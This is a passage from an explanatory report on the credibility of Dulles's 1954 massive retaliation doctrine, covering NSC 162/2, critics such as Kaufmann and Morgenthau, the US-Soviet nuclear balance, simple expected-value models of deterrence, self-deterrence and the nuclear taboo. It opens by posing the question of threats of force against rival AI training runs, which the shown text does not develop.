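# Massive Retaliation's Credibility Problem and Threats of Force Against AI Projects

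## Massive retaliation as announced in 1954

Massive retaliation is the usual name for a policy that John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State, announced in January 1954. The United States would deter even small communist attacks mainly by threatening a large, probably nuclear response at a time and place of its own choosing. Critics answered that nobody would believe this threat over a small attack, because carrying it out would harm the United States far more than giving way. Some strategists now propose that governments threaten force against a rival's AI training run, the long computation that produces an AI model, usually in large data centers. If adversaries in the 1950s did not believe the United States would retaliate massively over a small attack, would a government today believe a very large threat over a training run?

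These proposals mostly concern a rival that seems close to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks, so the challenge may not be small. But the comparison depends on what the United States actually threatened in 1954, which is less clear than the name "massive retaliation" suggests. Dulles hedged more than people tend to remember. Before he spoke, he and his colleagues had also adopted a secret paper that contained the main objection to the doctrine.

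### Korea and the budget

Dulles and President Dwight Eisenhower took office in January 1953, during the Korean War. North Korea had invaded the South in June 1950, the United States had sent an army under the United Nations flag, China had joined the North's side, and the front had settled near where the war began. An armistice followed in July 1953. In *The Evolution of Foreign Policy*, the speech that gave the doctrine its name, Dulles (1954) recalled that Washington had decided before the attack to leave Korea and that the attack had made it return. He complained that the enemy had chosen both the place and the style of fighting. A land war in Asia suited the side with more men, and it kept so many American troops on the mainland that the United States had no strategic reserve to use elsewhere.

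Cost worried the new administration at least as much. Dulles said the country's security efforts cost over $50 billion a year, with deficits of $9 billion projected for 1953 and $11 billion for 1954, even with taxes near wartime levels. The National Security Council (1953), the group of senior officials who advise the president on defense and foreign policy, had given a similar figure for fiscal 1953 ($9.4 billion) but expected a deficit of only $3.8 billion for 1954. Dulles was presumably describing the course the administration had inherited, and he had a reason to make it look bad. The Council did, however, expect large deficits in 1955 and 1956 at current levels of spending. Under existing law, tax cuts worth $5 billion a year would take effect in January 1954, and taxes raising another $3 billion a year would lapse in April.

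Officials treated this as a security problem in its own right. Earlier in 1953, the National Security Council's *Restatement of Basic National Security Policy* had named Soviet power and a serious weakening of the American economy as the two principal threats to the country's values and institutions. Dulles made a similar argument. He quoted Lenin on drawing opponents into efforts beyond their strength until they went bankrupt, and argued that a defense that exhausted the United States would give Soviet leaders what they wanted. On this view, every war like Korea was a partial Soviet success, even if the United States successfully defended the territory under attack.

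### NSC 162/2

Eisenhower approved the resulting policy paper, NSC 162/2, on October 30, 1953. NSC 162/2 called for a strong military posture, with emphasis on the ability to inflict "massive retaliatory damage by offensive striking power". The phrase was in official use about ten weeks before Dulles made it famous. The same paragraph called for American and allied forces that could move quickly against Soviet-bloc aggression and hold vital areas, and for an industrial base able to win a general war. Allies were to supply most of the ground forces to meet local attacks.

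The National Security Council decided that, in the event of hostilities, the United States would consider nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". It added that nobody should make this policy public without its further consideration. The policy let the armed forces plan on using nuclear weapons, which mattered a great deal to a military choosing between more divisions and more bombs, but it did not commit any president to using them in a particular fight. Eisenhower also attached a reservation to the emphasis on retaliation. If the Defense Department came to think that this wording worked against national security, the Secretary of Defense was to bring the matter back.

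The Council also graded its commitments. An attack on a NATO country, West Germany, Berlin, Japan, South Korea or several other listed places would mean war with the Soviet Union, or at least with China if China had attacked alone. An attack on Indochina or Formosa (Taiwan) would "probably" compel a military reaction, either at the point of attack or against the aggressor's power generally. In areas it did not regard as vital, the Council still wanted to uphold collective security through the United Nations to deter piecemeal aggression. The private list showed that the Council relied on the threat of general war more in some places than in others, but the public version had no such list.

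### The speech of January 12, 1954

Dulles spoke to the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy association in New York. He began by praising much of what the previous administration had done, including aid to Greece and Turkey and the Berlin airlift, but objected that most of it had been emergency action. The United States had fought in Korea, given billions in economic aid, and rearmed at a pace that brought large deficits in reaction to communist moves, not because it had decided in advance that these policies were wise. He argued that only reacting left the initiative to the enemy.

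From this he argued for what he called the "long haul". The Soviet leaders were planning for a whole historical era, he said, so the West needed a level of effort it could keep up for as long. The United States had proposed this approach to its NATO allies in April 1953, calling for a steady buildup of defensive strength, at a rate their economies could bear, backed by a strategic air force. Dulles reported that by December the allies had generally accepted it. They too had found the earlier pace of rearmament hard to sustain.

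Dulles then turned to the limits of local defense, meaning forces that stand where the attack comes. He said it would always be important, but no local defense could by itself contain the land power of the communist world, so "the further deterrent of massive retaliatory power" had to reinforce it. He did not propose to do away with local forces. He compared the arrangement to a town in which people lock their doors but do not post an armed guard in every house, because they rely on a common system that punishes burglars. Time's *Massive Retaliatory Power*, a report on the speech that month, has him describing the same idea as "community deterrent power". The comparison is slightly awkward because police run little risk of losing the town when they arrest a burglar, whereas by 1954 the Soviet Union was acquiring the means to hit back.

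In the sentence that people remember, Dulles said the government's basic decision was to rely mainly on "a great capacity to retaliate, instantly, by means and at places of our choosing." He gave two separate reasons. First, an aggressor with plenty of soldiers might attack in confidence if he knew that only soldiers would oppose him, so he must never be sure of that. Second, if the United States meant to meet every attack directly and on the spot, it had to be ready to fight in the Arctic and the tropics, by land, sea and air, with old weapons and new. If it could choose its reply, it could also choose which forces to buy, and get more security for less money.

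He applied the idea mostly to Asia. He claimed that the fighting in Korea had stopped because the communists faced the possibility that it would spread beyond the limits they had chosen. Historians have since argued over that claim. He warned that if the communists attacked again, the response would not necessarily stay within Korea. Open intervention by the Chinese army in Indochina, where France was fighting a communist-led independence movement, would have "grave consequences which might not be confined to Indochina". The United States would begin to withdraw ground troops from Korea and would keep Okinawa for the striking power it gave.

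Near the end of the speech, Dulles made a concession that his critics seldom quote. He did not claim to have a formula that would prevent every communist success, but he expected to ensure that any setbacks there might be would be local and temporary. He argued that time would favor the West if the United States could deter "such aggression as would mean general war". In light of this passage, the speech is a promise to deter large aggression, together with a hope that uncertainty would discourage the smaller kind. Leaders in Moscow and Beijing may not have read it that carefully.

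### What Dulles left out, and what he qualified

Dulles never named nuclear weapons as the means of retaliation. He mentioned atomic energy only once, in reference to Eisenhower's recent proposal to turn it to peaceful uses. The audience understood him anyway, since infantry could hardly provide a great capacity to retaliate instantly. His omission was consistent with the Council's decision to keep its own language on nuclear weapons secret. He also left open what size of attack would bring retaliation, whether the targets would be Moscow, Beijing or the attacking army, and who would give the order. Strictly, he promised only that the United States would depend on a capacity to retaliate instantly, not that it would use all of that capacity or use it every time.

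Time thought the speech was the clearest interpretation yet of the new policy, but within two months officials had given several others. A critic listed them that March in Teaching American History's *Observations on Massive Retaliation* (1954): Eisenhower said the doctrine was not new, Defense Secretary Charles Wilson played it down, and Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and his colleagues set out to explain it and "ended by explaining it away". The administration assured Congress and the allies that retaliation would need their consent, and agreed with the Army and Navy that conventional weapons were still necessary. Dulles himself accepted that the response in each case would depend on the facts.

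The same critic thought these concessions changed little, because the government was eliminating three active Army divisions, cutting naval personnel by 100,000 and extending the use of atomic weapons. He also counted 15 references to comparative cost in a speech of about 3,500 words, and wondered whether the strategy was mainly a way to save money. The budget evidence makes that a fair suspicion. A threat made to save money could still work, but the motive helps to explain why Dulles announced the doctrine in broader terms than the secret paper supported, since a narrow threat would not have justified the savings.

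Dulles set out a more careful version in "Policy for Security and Peace", published in the April 1954 issue of *Foreign Affairs*. He wrote that massive retaliation was not the most useful kind of power in all circumstances, and that the free world needed ways to respond selectively so that general war would never be its only option. He argued that the essential thing was for an aggressor to know beforehand that he would lose more than he could gain.

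This position was more reasonable but less distinctive. A country that wants to respond selectively needs forces suited to smaller responses, and those were the forces being cut. William Kaufmann, a political scientist at Princeton, pressed the resulting doubts about credibility later that year. In 1972, Peter Witteried, a US Army officer, argued in *A Strategy of Flexible Response* that Dulles, even in his later explanations, had failed to distinguish deterring an attack from coping with one that came anyway.

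### Deterrence and related terms

That distinction comes from the political scientist Glenn Snyder, whom Witteried quotes. Deterrence means discouraging an enemy from acting by confronting him with losses and risks greater than his likely gain, as the United States did when it warned Moscow that invading Western Europe would mean war. Defense means reducing one's own losses if the enemy acts anyway. Compellence means using a threat to make someone stop or undo what they are already doing. The standard example is President Kennedy's demand in October 1962 that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba. Compellence is usually harder than deterrence because the other side has to back down in public.

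A government can deter an attack in two ways. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm in return, whether or not that harm would stop the attack. American bombers, for example, could have destroyed Soviet cities without halting Soviet tanks in Germany. Deterrence by denial makes the attack likely to fail. This was the purpose of NATO's divisions in West Germany, although the Council judged in 1953 that they could not stop a full-scale attack from overrunning Western Europe.

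Credibility is the degree to which the threatened party believes the other side would carry out its threat. Soviet leaders had better reason to believe an American threat of nuclear war over West Germany, where an invading army would have had to fight American troops, than over a remote border post in Asia. A limited challenge is a hostile act that does the defender far less harm than a major war would. In September 1954, for example, China shelled Quemoy, a small island that Chinese Nationalist troops held.

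In these terms, Dulles wanted to rely less on denial and more on punishment. That seems a good trade-off against a large attack, which denial could not stop and which might lead to general war anyway. It is much harder to judge against a limited challenge, because the punishment is out of proportion to the offense, and the threatened state has to believe it would be carried out as well as fear it.

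### The nuclear balance from 1953 to 1960

The threat's credibility also depended on what the Soviet Union could do in return. The American totals below come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). The Soviet totals are outside estimates that appear in *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, published by CNDP, an Indian disarmament coalition. They are less reliable; the American figures in the same table are higher than the official count.

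| Year | US warheads | US explosive power (megatons) | Soviet warheads (estimate) | US strategic delivery | Soviet means of reaching the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 1,169 | 73 | 120 | Bombers only | Bombers on one-way missions |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 2,880 | 200 | Bombers only | Bombers; long-range types enter the count in 1956 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 20,491 | 1,605 | Bombers, with a few land-based and submarine missiles | Long-range bombers, submarine missiles, first intercontinental missiles |

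The hydrogen bomb caused the jump in explosive power between 1953 and 1955. The number of American warheads doubled while their total megatonnage rose about fortyfold, so the average weapon grew from about 60 kilotons, roughly four times the Hiroshima bomb, to more than a megaton.

Bombers carried nearly all the strategic weapons. For 1960, the Natural Resources Defense Council's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* estimates 6,954 strategic warheads on bombers, 13 on intercontinental missiles and 34 on submarines. Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, counts 2,041 B-47s and 744 B-52s among the Air Force's purchases over the years, though they were never all in service at once. The National Security Council had noted in 1953 that effective use of strategic air power against the Soviet Union would require foreign airfields for some years, and that in most cases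 their use would depend on the host's consent. Retaliation at "places of our choosing" therefore depended partly on other governments' decisions.

Soviet long-range forces grew from a much smaller base. In 1953 the National Security Council believed that Soviet aircraft could do serious damage to the United States by flying there without enough fuel to return. The tables of Soviet long-range forces in Norris and Cochran (1997) begin in 1956 for bombers, 1958 for submarine missiles and 1960 for intercontinental missiles. According to *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a CIA history of the agency's work on Soviet forces, such weapons were for a long time only "a kind of veneer" on a military built for war on the Eurasian continent. Even in 1962, the Soviet Union had 155 heavy bombers and 44 intercontinental missiles, compared with 1,300 strategic bombers and 156 intercontinental missiles for the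 United States, according to Portland State University's *U.S.-USSR Strategic Forces, 1962*.

On these figures the United States had roughly ten to twelve warheads for every Soviet one in all three years. But an American president weighing nuclear war over a small attack would have cared more about how many Soviet bombs might land on American cities, and that number was rising from a low base with no obvious ceiling. The threat could therefore have become less believable between 1953 and 1960 even though the ratio stayed about the same. *Basic National Security Policy*, the National Security Council paper drafted at the end of 1954 to replace NSC 162/2, described the communist challenge, including the Soviet approach to "nuclear plenty", as a greater peril than any the country had faced before.

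The National Security Council had already addressed this problem in NSC 162/2, which said that fear of an atomic reaction should still inhibit local aggression, but that growing Soviet atomic power might weaken the effect at the periphery. As general war became more devastating for both sides, the threat to resort to it would become "less available as a sanction against local aggression". The Council advised making clear to Moscow which actions would almost certainly bring on general war, so that neither side blundered into it. It also aimed to build a strong position "prior to the achievement of mutual atomic plenty", which suggests that at least some of its members regarded the American advantage as temporary. Dulles gave his speech about ten weeks later and did not mention that the advantage might be temporary.

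## Why critics said the threat would not be believed

The National Security Council kept its doubts about the threat secret, but people outside the government came to much the same doubts within weeks of the speech. By late March 1954, according to Time's *The New Focus* (1954), a confused discussion of what Dulles had meant had spread across the country. Hans Morgenthau, the University of Chicago political scientist who counted Dulles's references to cost in "Observations on Massive Retaliation", joined in that month. Teaching American History lists that text under his name, and it is probably the article "Will It Deter Aggression?", which Miyashita's bibliography of Morgenthau's writings places in *The New Republic* of March 29, 1954.

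William Kaufmann turned these doubts into a theory of deterrence. His mentor at Yale, Bernard Brodie, had argued in 1946 that the value of nuclear weapons lay in threatening to use them, and Kaufmann asked what such a threat would need to succeed. Princeton published his essay, "The Requirements of Deterrence", in November 1954. He reprinted it in *Military Policy and National Security* (1956), a collection he edited that included chapters by Craig, Hilsman and colleagues. In *A Review of William W. Kaufmann's The McNamara Strategy*, Brodie (1965) remembered the essay as a careful and sharp rebuttal of Dulles.

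### What a threat needs

Kaufmann began with a case where the defender knows who the attacker is. To be deterred, the attacker must believe that the United States is able to act, that its action would do the attacker more harm than the objective is worth, and that it really would act in the situation it has named. *Realistically imagining the unimaginable* (Li, 2018), a history thesis on Kaufmann, quotes this passage and reports that Kaufmann thought massive retaliation failed on all three counts.

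That verdict seems too harsh on capability, since the United States plainly had the warheads and the bombers. The objection makes more sense if capability means being able to respond usefully to the attack at hand. Morgenthau pointed out that dropping atomic bombs on Moscow or Beijing would be no answer to a communist revolution in Italy or Indochina, and he considered revolution a more immediate danger to the West than open invasion. Dulles had already conceded that he knew no formula for preventing every communist success, so he and Morgenthau disagreed more about which danger mattered most than about what bombs could do.

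The United States more easily met the requirement that the threatened damage outweigh any gain from attacking. Morgenthau granted that no sane government would start a local war if it knew its cities and factories would be destroyed. But he could imagine a crisis in Central Europe that mattered so much to Soviet leaders that they would act despite the risk. The threat would then fail even though they believed it, so making it more credible would not solve the problem.

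Most of the argument therefore concerns the third requirement, intentions. Soviet leaders could not observe what an American president would do in a future crisis. Kaufmann thought they would infer it from what the United States had done before, what its officials said, and what the American public and the allies seemed willing to accept.

### What Moscow could observe

The United States had fought in Korea for three years and suffered 137,000 casualties without using a nuclear weapon. Kaufmann took this as strong evidence that it would not use one in the next small war either. His more recent case was Indochina, where the French lost their main battle against the communist-led Viet Minh in the spring of 1954 and the United States stayed out. Dulles had warned against open intervention by the Chinese army, which never came, so strictly speaking his threat was not tested. But a Soviet observer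 would have seen the communists win without any retaliation, a few months after the speech.

A defender of Dulles could reasonably answer that most of the Korean record belonged to President Truman, and that the speech was meant to announce that Eisenhower would act differently. A new government can break with old habits, and Dulles believed that Eisenhower's willingness to widen the war had helped to end it. However, the best evidence of a change, the Council's decision on nuclear weapons, was secret, so Soviet leaders had to judge mainly from the speech and what officials said about it.

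Those statements were not consistent with one another. In the weeks after the speech, Dulles spent much time explaining it to reporters and to Congress. Time's *Emphasis on Capacity* quotes him as saying at a press conference, "In no place did I say we would retaliate instantly". He added that the United States might do so if conditions called for it, and that the essential thing was to have the capacity. The promise to seek the consent of Congress and the allies was also hard to reconcile with instant retaliation.

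In his 1956 article *Force and Diplomacy in the Nuclear Age*, Henry Kissinger, then a young scholar at Harvard, objected to Eisenhower's phrase "there is no alternative to peace" because it relieved Soviet leaders of much of the risk in an aggressive move. He acknowledged that Eisenhower had also said, in December 1954, that nobody should think the United States wanted peace at any price. But Kissinger thought nobody could decide in the abstract how much to give up for peace. Soviet leaders also spoke of the horrors of hydrogen war, but Kissinger argued that their statements did not cancel out the American ones, because it mattered which side would have to start the war. A Soviet Union with a range of weapons could create situations that the United States could escape only by starting a nuclear war.

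Opinion in allied countries was also skeptical. Morgenthau noted that Lester Pearson, Canada's foreign minister, had publicly questioned the doctrine. He also quoted the *Times* of London, which could see an economic reason for claiming a great strategic change but had trouble seeing what the change was. The Spectator (1954) observed in March that governments on both sides plainly did not expect a world war soon. This belief let Washington announce instant retaliation without starting a world war, but it also let Moscow and Beijing send material support to small wars.

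This evidence makes Kaufmann's inference plausible but does not prove it. Past restraint is a good guide only to similar cases, and neither Korea nor Indochina resembled an attack on West Germany. His evidence applies mainly to places where the United States had the least at stake.

### Retreat or general war

In Kaufmann's view, a threat so far out of proportion to a limited challenge invites the adversary to test it. He can choose an attack small enough that general war over it seems absurd. The United States must then either start a nuclear war over something minor or do nothing and lose the objective and some of its reputation. If it does nothing, its next threat will be harder to believe, perhaps even one over a place that matters much more.

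Adlai Stevenson, the Democrat Eisenhower beat in 1952, made this criticism to a general audience in a March 1954 speech. He asked whether the administration was leaving the country to choose between inaction and thermonuclear war, and so inviting Moscow and Beijing to nibble at the free world. Such nibbling later became known as salami tactics, which means advancing in steps that are each too small to justify the threatened response.

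Morgenthau described the same dilemma in terms of military spending. He argued that before 1954 the United States could respond to a local attack by doing nothing, resisting on the spot, or striking its source with atomic bombs. By moving money from conventional to atomic forces, the administration was reducing its ability to resist on the spot. Kaufmann expected that a president who had to choose between doing nothing and using the bomb would probably do nothing, and that the enemy would know it. Morgenthau thought instead that the same choice would increase the temptation to use the bomb.

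Kaufmann and Morgenthau could both be right about different presidents or different crises. But to the extent that Morgenthau was right, the threat was more believable than Kaufmann allowed, and the objection to it is that it was dangerous. Critics often argued at once that the threat was unbelievable and that it was dangerous, without noticing that each complaint weakens the other.

Dulles's reply, that he had never promised all-out war over every incident, answers part of this argument. It corrects the caricature in which a border skirmish leads automatically to the bombing of Moscow, and it lets a president leave a small challenge unanswered without breaking his word. But a threat that excludes small challenges does not deter them, so something else must. Dulles's answer in April was selective response. Witteried thought that the lack of forces for this purpose also reduced the United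 States' influence in ordinary diplomacy, because a government gets little leverage from power it could rationally use only under extreme provocation.

### Fitting the response to the challenge

Kaufmann proposed making the response fit the challenge. If the United States showed that it was willing and able to intervene "with great conventional power in the peripheral areas, after the manner of Korea," he thought it would have a reasonable chance of preventing attacks there. The enemy would have good reason to believe this smaller threat, because the United States had done the same thing before. He therefore used Korea as evidence both that America would not use nuclear weapons over a small attack and that it would send an army.

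This was a proposal for deterrence by denial, at least in part. An attacker who expects to meet an American army has to consider that he may lose the battle as well as suffer for starting it. If he attacks anyway, the army can still try to hold the ground, whereas a bomber force that has failed to deter can only fight the war it was supposed to prevent.

Dulles had already answered this objection in the January speech by arguing that the United States could not afford to prepare for every kind of war in every climate. Morgenthau, although a critic, conceded much of this. He accepted that the country could not have fought two Korean wars at the same time, and he gave the new policy credit for allowing that there might be local attacks it could not answer. If he was right, the United States would still be vulnerable to an enemy who could start a second war while the first was under way.

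The critics answered that Dulles was comparing the wrong costs. Morgenthau ended his article by remarking that a Korean War, even an endless one, would be cheaper in every respect than an atomic war. Dean Acheson, who had been Secretary of State for most of the Korean War, wrote the same month that a war like Korea was the only kind anyone could afford. In his 1956 essay "Limited Warfare", Kaufmann wrote that "a hundred Koreas would still be cheaper" than a nuclear exchange with the Soviet Union. He also argued that Korea need not have cost so much, because enough well-trained troops in the Far East in June 1950 might have held the front near the original border from the start.

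This comparison is sound if the alternative to a limited war is a nuclear war. Dulles would have said that the alternative was no war, because the threat would prevent it. The affordability argument therefore depends on whether the enemy would believe the threat, which neither side could determine from budget figures.

The two sides also disagreed about how much military spending the economy could support. Li reports that Kaufmann was confident the country could triple its military budget, a bold claim when the government was already running large deficits. But his proposal needed far less than that, because he wanted a force that could go where it was needed, which is much cheaper than a garrison on every border.

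The Army had its own reasons to like Kaufmann's essay. It was losing divisions, and according to *William W. Kaufmann* (2009), an obituary by a former student, its chiefs were looking for a way to justify its existence. Officers passed the essay around and rewrote Army doctrine to match. If the wish to save money makes Dulles's argument somewhat suspect, the Army's enthusiasm for Kaufmann's is just as suspect, because the Army wanted to keep its divisions.

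Kaufmann himself gave a reason to doubt his remedy. He warned in 1956 that attitudes formed before a war can change very quickly once it begins, and that war tends to draw both sides into using more destructive means, so a limited war might not stay limited. Brodie suggested in his 1965 review that a government can go too far in adding milder options, because they may make the penalty look smaller or less certain than the attacker would otherwise have feared.

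### Limited war, with and without nuclear weapons

Many of the critics agreed that the United States should prepare for limited war, but they disagreed about whether such a war could include nuclear weapons. In *Foreign Affairs* in January 1954, the month of Dulles's speech, Brodie suggested that strategic bombing might have to be held back in future because it had become too efficient. Later that year he published "Unlimited Weapons and Limited War", which makes much the same case as Kaufmann's essay. The overlap ended their friendship. According to Li, when Kaufmann sent Brodie the manuscript of his book two years later, Brodie had forgotten that Kaufmann's essay dated from 1954 and accused him of plagiarism. Kaufmann added references to Brodie's work, but the two remained distant even when they worked in the same division at the RAND Corporation, an Air Force-sponsored research institute.

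Sir Anthony Buzzard, a retired British rear admiral, proposed "graduated deterrence" in 1956. He wanted Western governments to distinguish between tactical use of nuclear weapons, against armies in the field, and strategic use against cities, so that they could threaten the first without the second. Massive retaliation explicitly ruled out this distinction. According to American Foreign Relations, the idea was that nuclear threats become credible only when the response is in proportion to the attack.

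Kissinger made a similar argument in a 1955 article on the "grey areas", his term for the countries around the edge of the communist world that lay outside NATO. He argued that as Soviet nuclear forces grew, Americans would become less willing to risk all-out war over such places. In *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* (1957), he concluded that the United States should invest more in tactical nuclear weapons and accept that it might have to fight a limited nuclear war. These weapons appealed because they might offset the communist advantage in soldiers at an affordable price, which would meet both Dulles's objection about the budget and Kaufmann's about credibility.

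Kaufmann wanted to avoid tactical nuclear weapons wherever possible, although he allowed that the defense of Europe might need them. In 1958 he wrote a strongly critical review of Kissinger's book, which almost every other reviewer had praised. He later devised a limited nuclear option himself at RAND, as a strategy of desperation. Witteried explains that the main difficulty was the risk of escalation to all-out war, since the Soviet Union acquired its own tactical nuclear weapons during the 1950s. A threat to use these weapons over a small attack therefore had much the same weakness as the threat of massive retaliation it was supposed to replace.

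Robert Osgood, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, argued in *Limited War* (1957) that a government should fight only for political aims it has defined, and with no more force than those aims justify. He thought Americans found this hard because they tended to treat war as a crusade that must end in total victory. A public that dislikes limited wars may give its leaders little support for fighting them, so an enemy might come to doubt the conventional threat as well as the nuclear one.

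### Was Dulles's theory of deterrence the better one?

Morton Kaplan, another political scientist at Chicago, argued in 1958 that Dulles had a better theory of deterrence than Kaufmann. There is a serious case for Kaplan's view, and some simple arithmetic makes it clearer.

Suppose an attacker would gain G if nobody retaliated and lose C if the United States did, and he puts the chance of retaliation at p. If he cares only about the average outcome, he should attack only if (1 − p) × G is greater than p × C, which means p is less than G / (G + C). If C is 99 times G, the threshold is 1 percent. He should not attack if he thinks the chance of retaliation is higher than that, even if he is almost sure the threat is a bluff.

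On this reasoning, a terrible threat does not have to be very credible to work. A conventional defense may be nearly certain, but it limits what the attacker can lose. Dulles had relied on the same kind of doubt in his speech. The argument also weakens a common reading of Kaufmann, that a threat is worthless if the enemy mostly disbelieves it.

But the attacker can choose how much to take. Because a smaller prize justifies less risk, taking less helps him only if the chance of retaliation falls faster than the value of the prize. The critics thought it did, since a president who might start a nuclear war over a country would hardly start one over a village. If the chance of retaliation is effectively zero for a small enough attack, the expected harm to the attacker is also effectively zero, however destructive retaliation would be. Dulles's argument is therefore stronger for sizable attacks,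 and Kaufmann's is stronger for the small, ambiguous ones that concerned him most.

### How much depended on Soviet weapons

According to Kaufmann's former student, the first point of Kaufmann's 1954 essay was that the threat would stop being credible once the Soviet Union had enough nuclear weapons to fire back. Morgenthau similarly wrote that atomic retaliation is a sure deterrent only for a country with a monopoly, or at least a vast superiority, in atomic weapons. He asked what would happen if the other side could retaliate against the retaliation, or prevent it by striking first.

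Some of the premises depend on Soviet weapons. A president has much more reason not to carry out the threat if he expects to lose American cities, and allies within range of Soviet bombers have more reason to object. Even the American ability to carry out the threat is in doubt if the Soviets might destroy the bombers on the ground. But the requirement that the punishment exceed the gain depends only on what American weapons could do and how much the attacker wants the prize. Morgenthau's point that bombs are no answer to a revolution doesn't depend on Soviet weapons either.

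The Korean War gave reason to doubt the threat, because the United States did not use nuclear weapons there even though Soviet forces could then do it much less harm and China had no nuclear weapons. Something other than Soviet retaliation must have restrained American leaders, whether allied opinion, a wish to save the weapons for Europe, or reluctance to kill on that scale for a limited purpose. If so, growing Soviet forces made an existing problem worse, and the threat to answer a small attack with nuclear weapons would have been doubtful even against an enemy that could not retaliate.

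## When a threat deters the country that makes it

Strategists later used the term "self-deterrence" for the kind of restraint that American leaders showed in Korea. A country deters itself when it holds back from a threatened act because carrying it out would harm its own interests.

A country may also fail to act on a threat for reasons other than self-deterrence. It may lack the bombers to carry the threat out, in which case it has no decision to make. Or it may have been bluffing, whereas a self-deterred government may have been sincere when it made the threat and changed its mind when it had to give the order. An adversary cannot easily tell these cases apart, since in each one he attacks and the country does not retaliate.

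Self-deterrence is harder to separate from ordinary deterrence by the enemy, and writers disagree about where to draw the line. Michaels (2024), in *Rethinking the Relevance of Self-Deterrence*, traces the term to the late 1970s and early 1980s, when it usually referred to American or NATO reluctance to use nuclear weapons. He thinks it was a mistake to apply the term to fear of Soviet retaliation, which he would call deterrence. He reserves self-deterrence for fear of consequences that the adversary has not threatened, such as losing allies. The political scientist T. V. Paul, whom Michaels quotes, limits it further, to "self-imposed reputational concerns arising from moral, legal, and other normative considerations".

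The narrow definitions can be awkward to apply. In October 1962, President Kennedy worried that if he attacked Cuba, the Soviet Union would seize West Berlin. A Soviet statement the month before had vaguely threatened nuclear retaliation but had not mentioned Berlin, so Michaels counts Kennedy's fear as self-deterrence. If the statement had mentioned Berlin, the same fear would have counted as ordinary deterrence.

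A wider meaning of self-deterrence is more useful for judging whether a threat is believable. A Soviet leader who wonders whether the United States would really bomb Moscow over a small island cares about the total harm to the United States, and it makes little difference to him whether that harm would come from Soviet bombers or angry allies. From here on, this report therefore counts fear of retaliation as self-deterrence when it stops a country from carrying out its own threat. Ordinary deterrence by an enemy also covers acts that nobody has threatened, such as an unprovoked attack.

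### When carrying out a threat is worthwhile

Let V be what a country would lose by yielding, and c the cost of using force even if nobody hits back. Let p be the chance that using force brings major retaliation, and W the loss if it does. Carrying out the threat is worthwhile only if

V > c + pW

The right-hand side matches the "costs and/or risks" in a common definition of deterrence by Alexander George and Richard Smoke, which Michaels quotes. Here c is the cost and pW is the risk, and they discourage the country that made the threat.

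Suppose, for illustration, that V = 5, c = 2 and W = 1,000. The threat is then credible only if p is below 0.003. If p is 0.001, the expected loss from using force is 2 + 1 = 3, which is less than 5, so the threat is credible. If p is 0.01, the expected loss is 2 + 10 = 12, and the threat is not credible, even though nobody's resolve has changed. With these numbers, the decision depends on whether the chance of a major war is one in a thousand or one in a hundred, which no president in 1954 could have known.

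The condition also explains why a country's threat can be believable in one place but not in another. If V were 500, as it might be for a major ally, the threat would stay believable until p reached almost 0.5. A limited challenge has a small V by definition, so even a very small risk of general war can outweigh it.

Here p is the chance that the enemy hits back. In the argument over Kaplan's defense of Dulles, the attacker's calculation used a different probability, the chance that the United States would retaliate. The two are connected because an attacker who can see that V is less than c + pW has good reason to think American retaliation unlikely. He can make it even less likely by building more weapons, which raises W.

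The inequality assumes that a government cares only about the average outcome, but many leaders would want to avoid even a small chance of losing their cities. And if yielding might also lead to a major war later, p should include only the extra risk from using force now.

### The Soviet ability to hit back

The loss W grew during the 1950s as the Soviet Union acquired more ways to reach the United States. Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, writes that the United States became vulnerable to Soviet nuclear retaliation in roughly the late 1950s. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, expected that the Soviet Union would become able to attack far more heavily with little warning.

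Wohlstetter mainly worried that such an attack would destroy American bombers on the ground. He argued that a force deters an attack only if it can survive one and strike back, and that many experts overlooked this when they assumed a few bombs would be enough. His reasoning should also apply to the Soviet side. If the United States struck first, it might destroy much of the Soviet force, and retaliation would then do less damage than the full force could have done.

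That would make the American threat more credible, but perhaps not credible enough over a small challenge. If a first strike reduced W from 1,000 to 100 in the illustrative example, a 5 percent chance of retaliation would still make the expected loss 2 + 5 = 7, which is more than the 5 at stake. The president would also have to start a large-scale nuclear war to limit the damage from answering a small attack.

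### Allied and foreign objections

In late November 1950, President Truman accidentally gave the impression at a press conference that he was actively considering atomic weapons for Korea. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, hurried to Washington. Tannenwald cites a report of Third World officials complaining that the United States was willing to use weapons of mass destruction on Asians but not on Europeans. A State Department officer had warned earlier that month that world opinion would react much more strongly to atomic bombing than to conventional bombing with the same military results. He thought the bomb had the status of "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning".

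American leaders' concern was partly practical. They feared that using the bomb in Korea would lose them support in Asia and elsewhere that they would need in a future war with the Soviet Union. This loss is part of c, because it would occur even if Moscow never retaliated.

NSC 68, the National Security Council's main policy paper of 1950, judged that Americans would probably rally behind a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, although many would doubt that it was just (quoted in Schwartz, 2024). It expected those doubts to be more widespread in other countries, particularly in Western Europe.

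More recent evidence suggests that publics may object less to a friendly country's nuclear strike than NSC 68 assumed. In survey experiments in the United States and India, described in Lawfare by the researcher who ran them, support for nuclear use was no lower when an allied or partner country carried out the attack than when the respondents' own government did. Between 37 and 54 percent supported a strike by a foreign country. However, none of the targets in these scenarios had nuclear weapons. Western Europeans in the 1950s, who lived within reach of Soviet bombers, had a reason to fear retaliation that these respondents did not.

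### The nuclear taboo

Tannenwald argues that moral revulsion restrained American leaders as well. She distinguishes the nuclear taboo, a shared belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong, from the fact that nobody has used them in war since 1945. Fear of nuclear retaliation cannot explain why the United States did not use them in Vietnam or against Iraq in 1991, or why Britain did not use them in the Falklands. It also cannot explain why countries without nuclear weapons attacked countries that had them, as China did in Korea. Tannenwald suggests that these countries may have expected their opponents not to use nuclear weapons.

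She tested this by examining how American officials reasoned about using nuclear weapons against Japan in 1945, in Korea, in Vietnam and in the 1991 Gulf War. If only material considerations mattered, officials should have talked about escalation, targets and the supply of bombs. If there was a taboo, some of them should also have said that using the bomb was wrong in itself, or treated other people's belief that it was wrong as a constraint.

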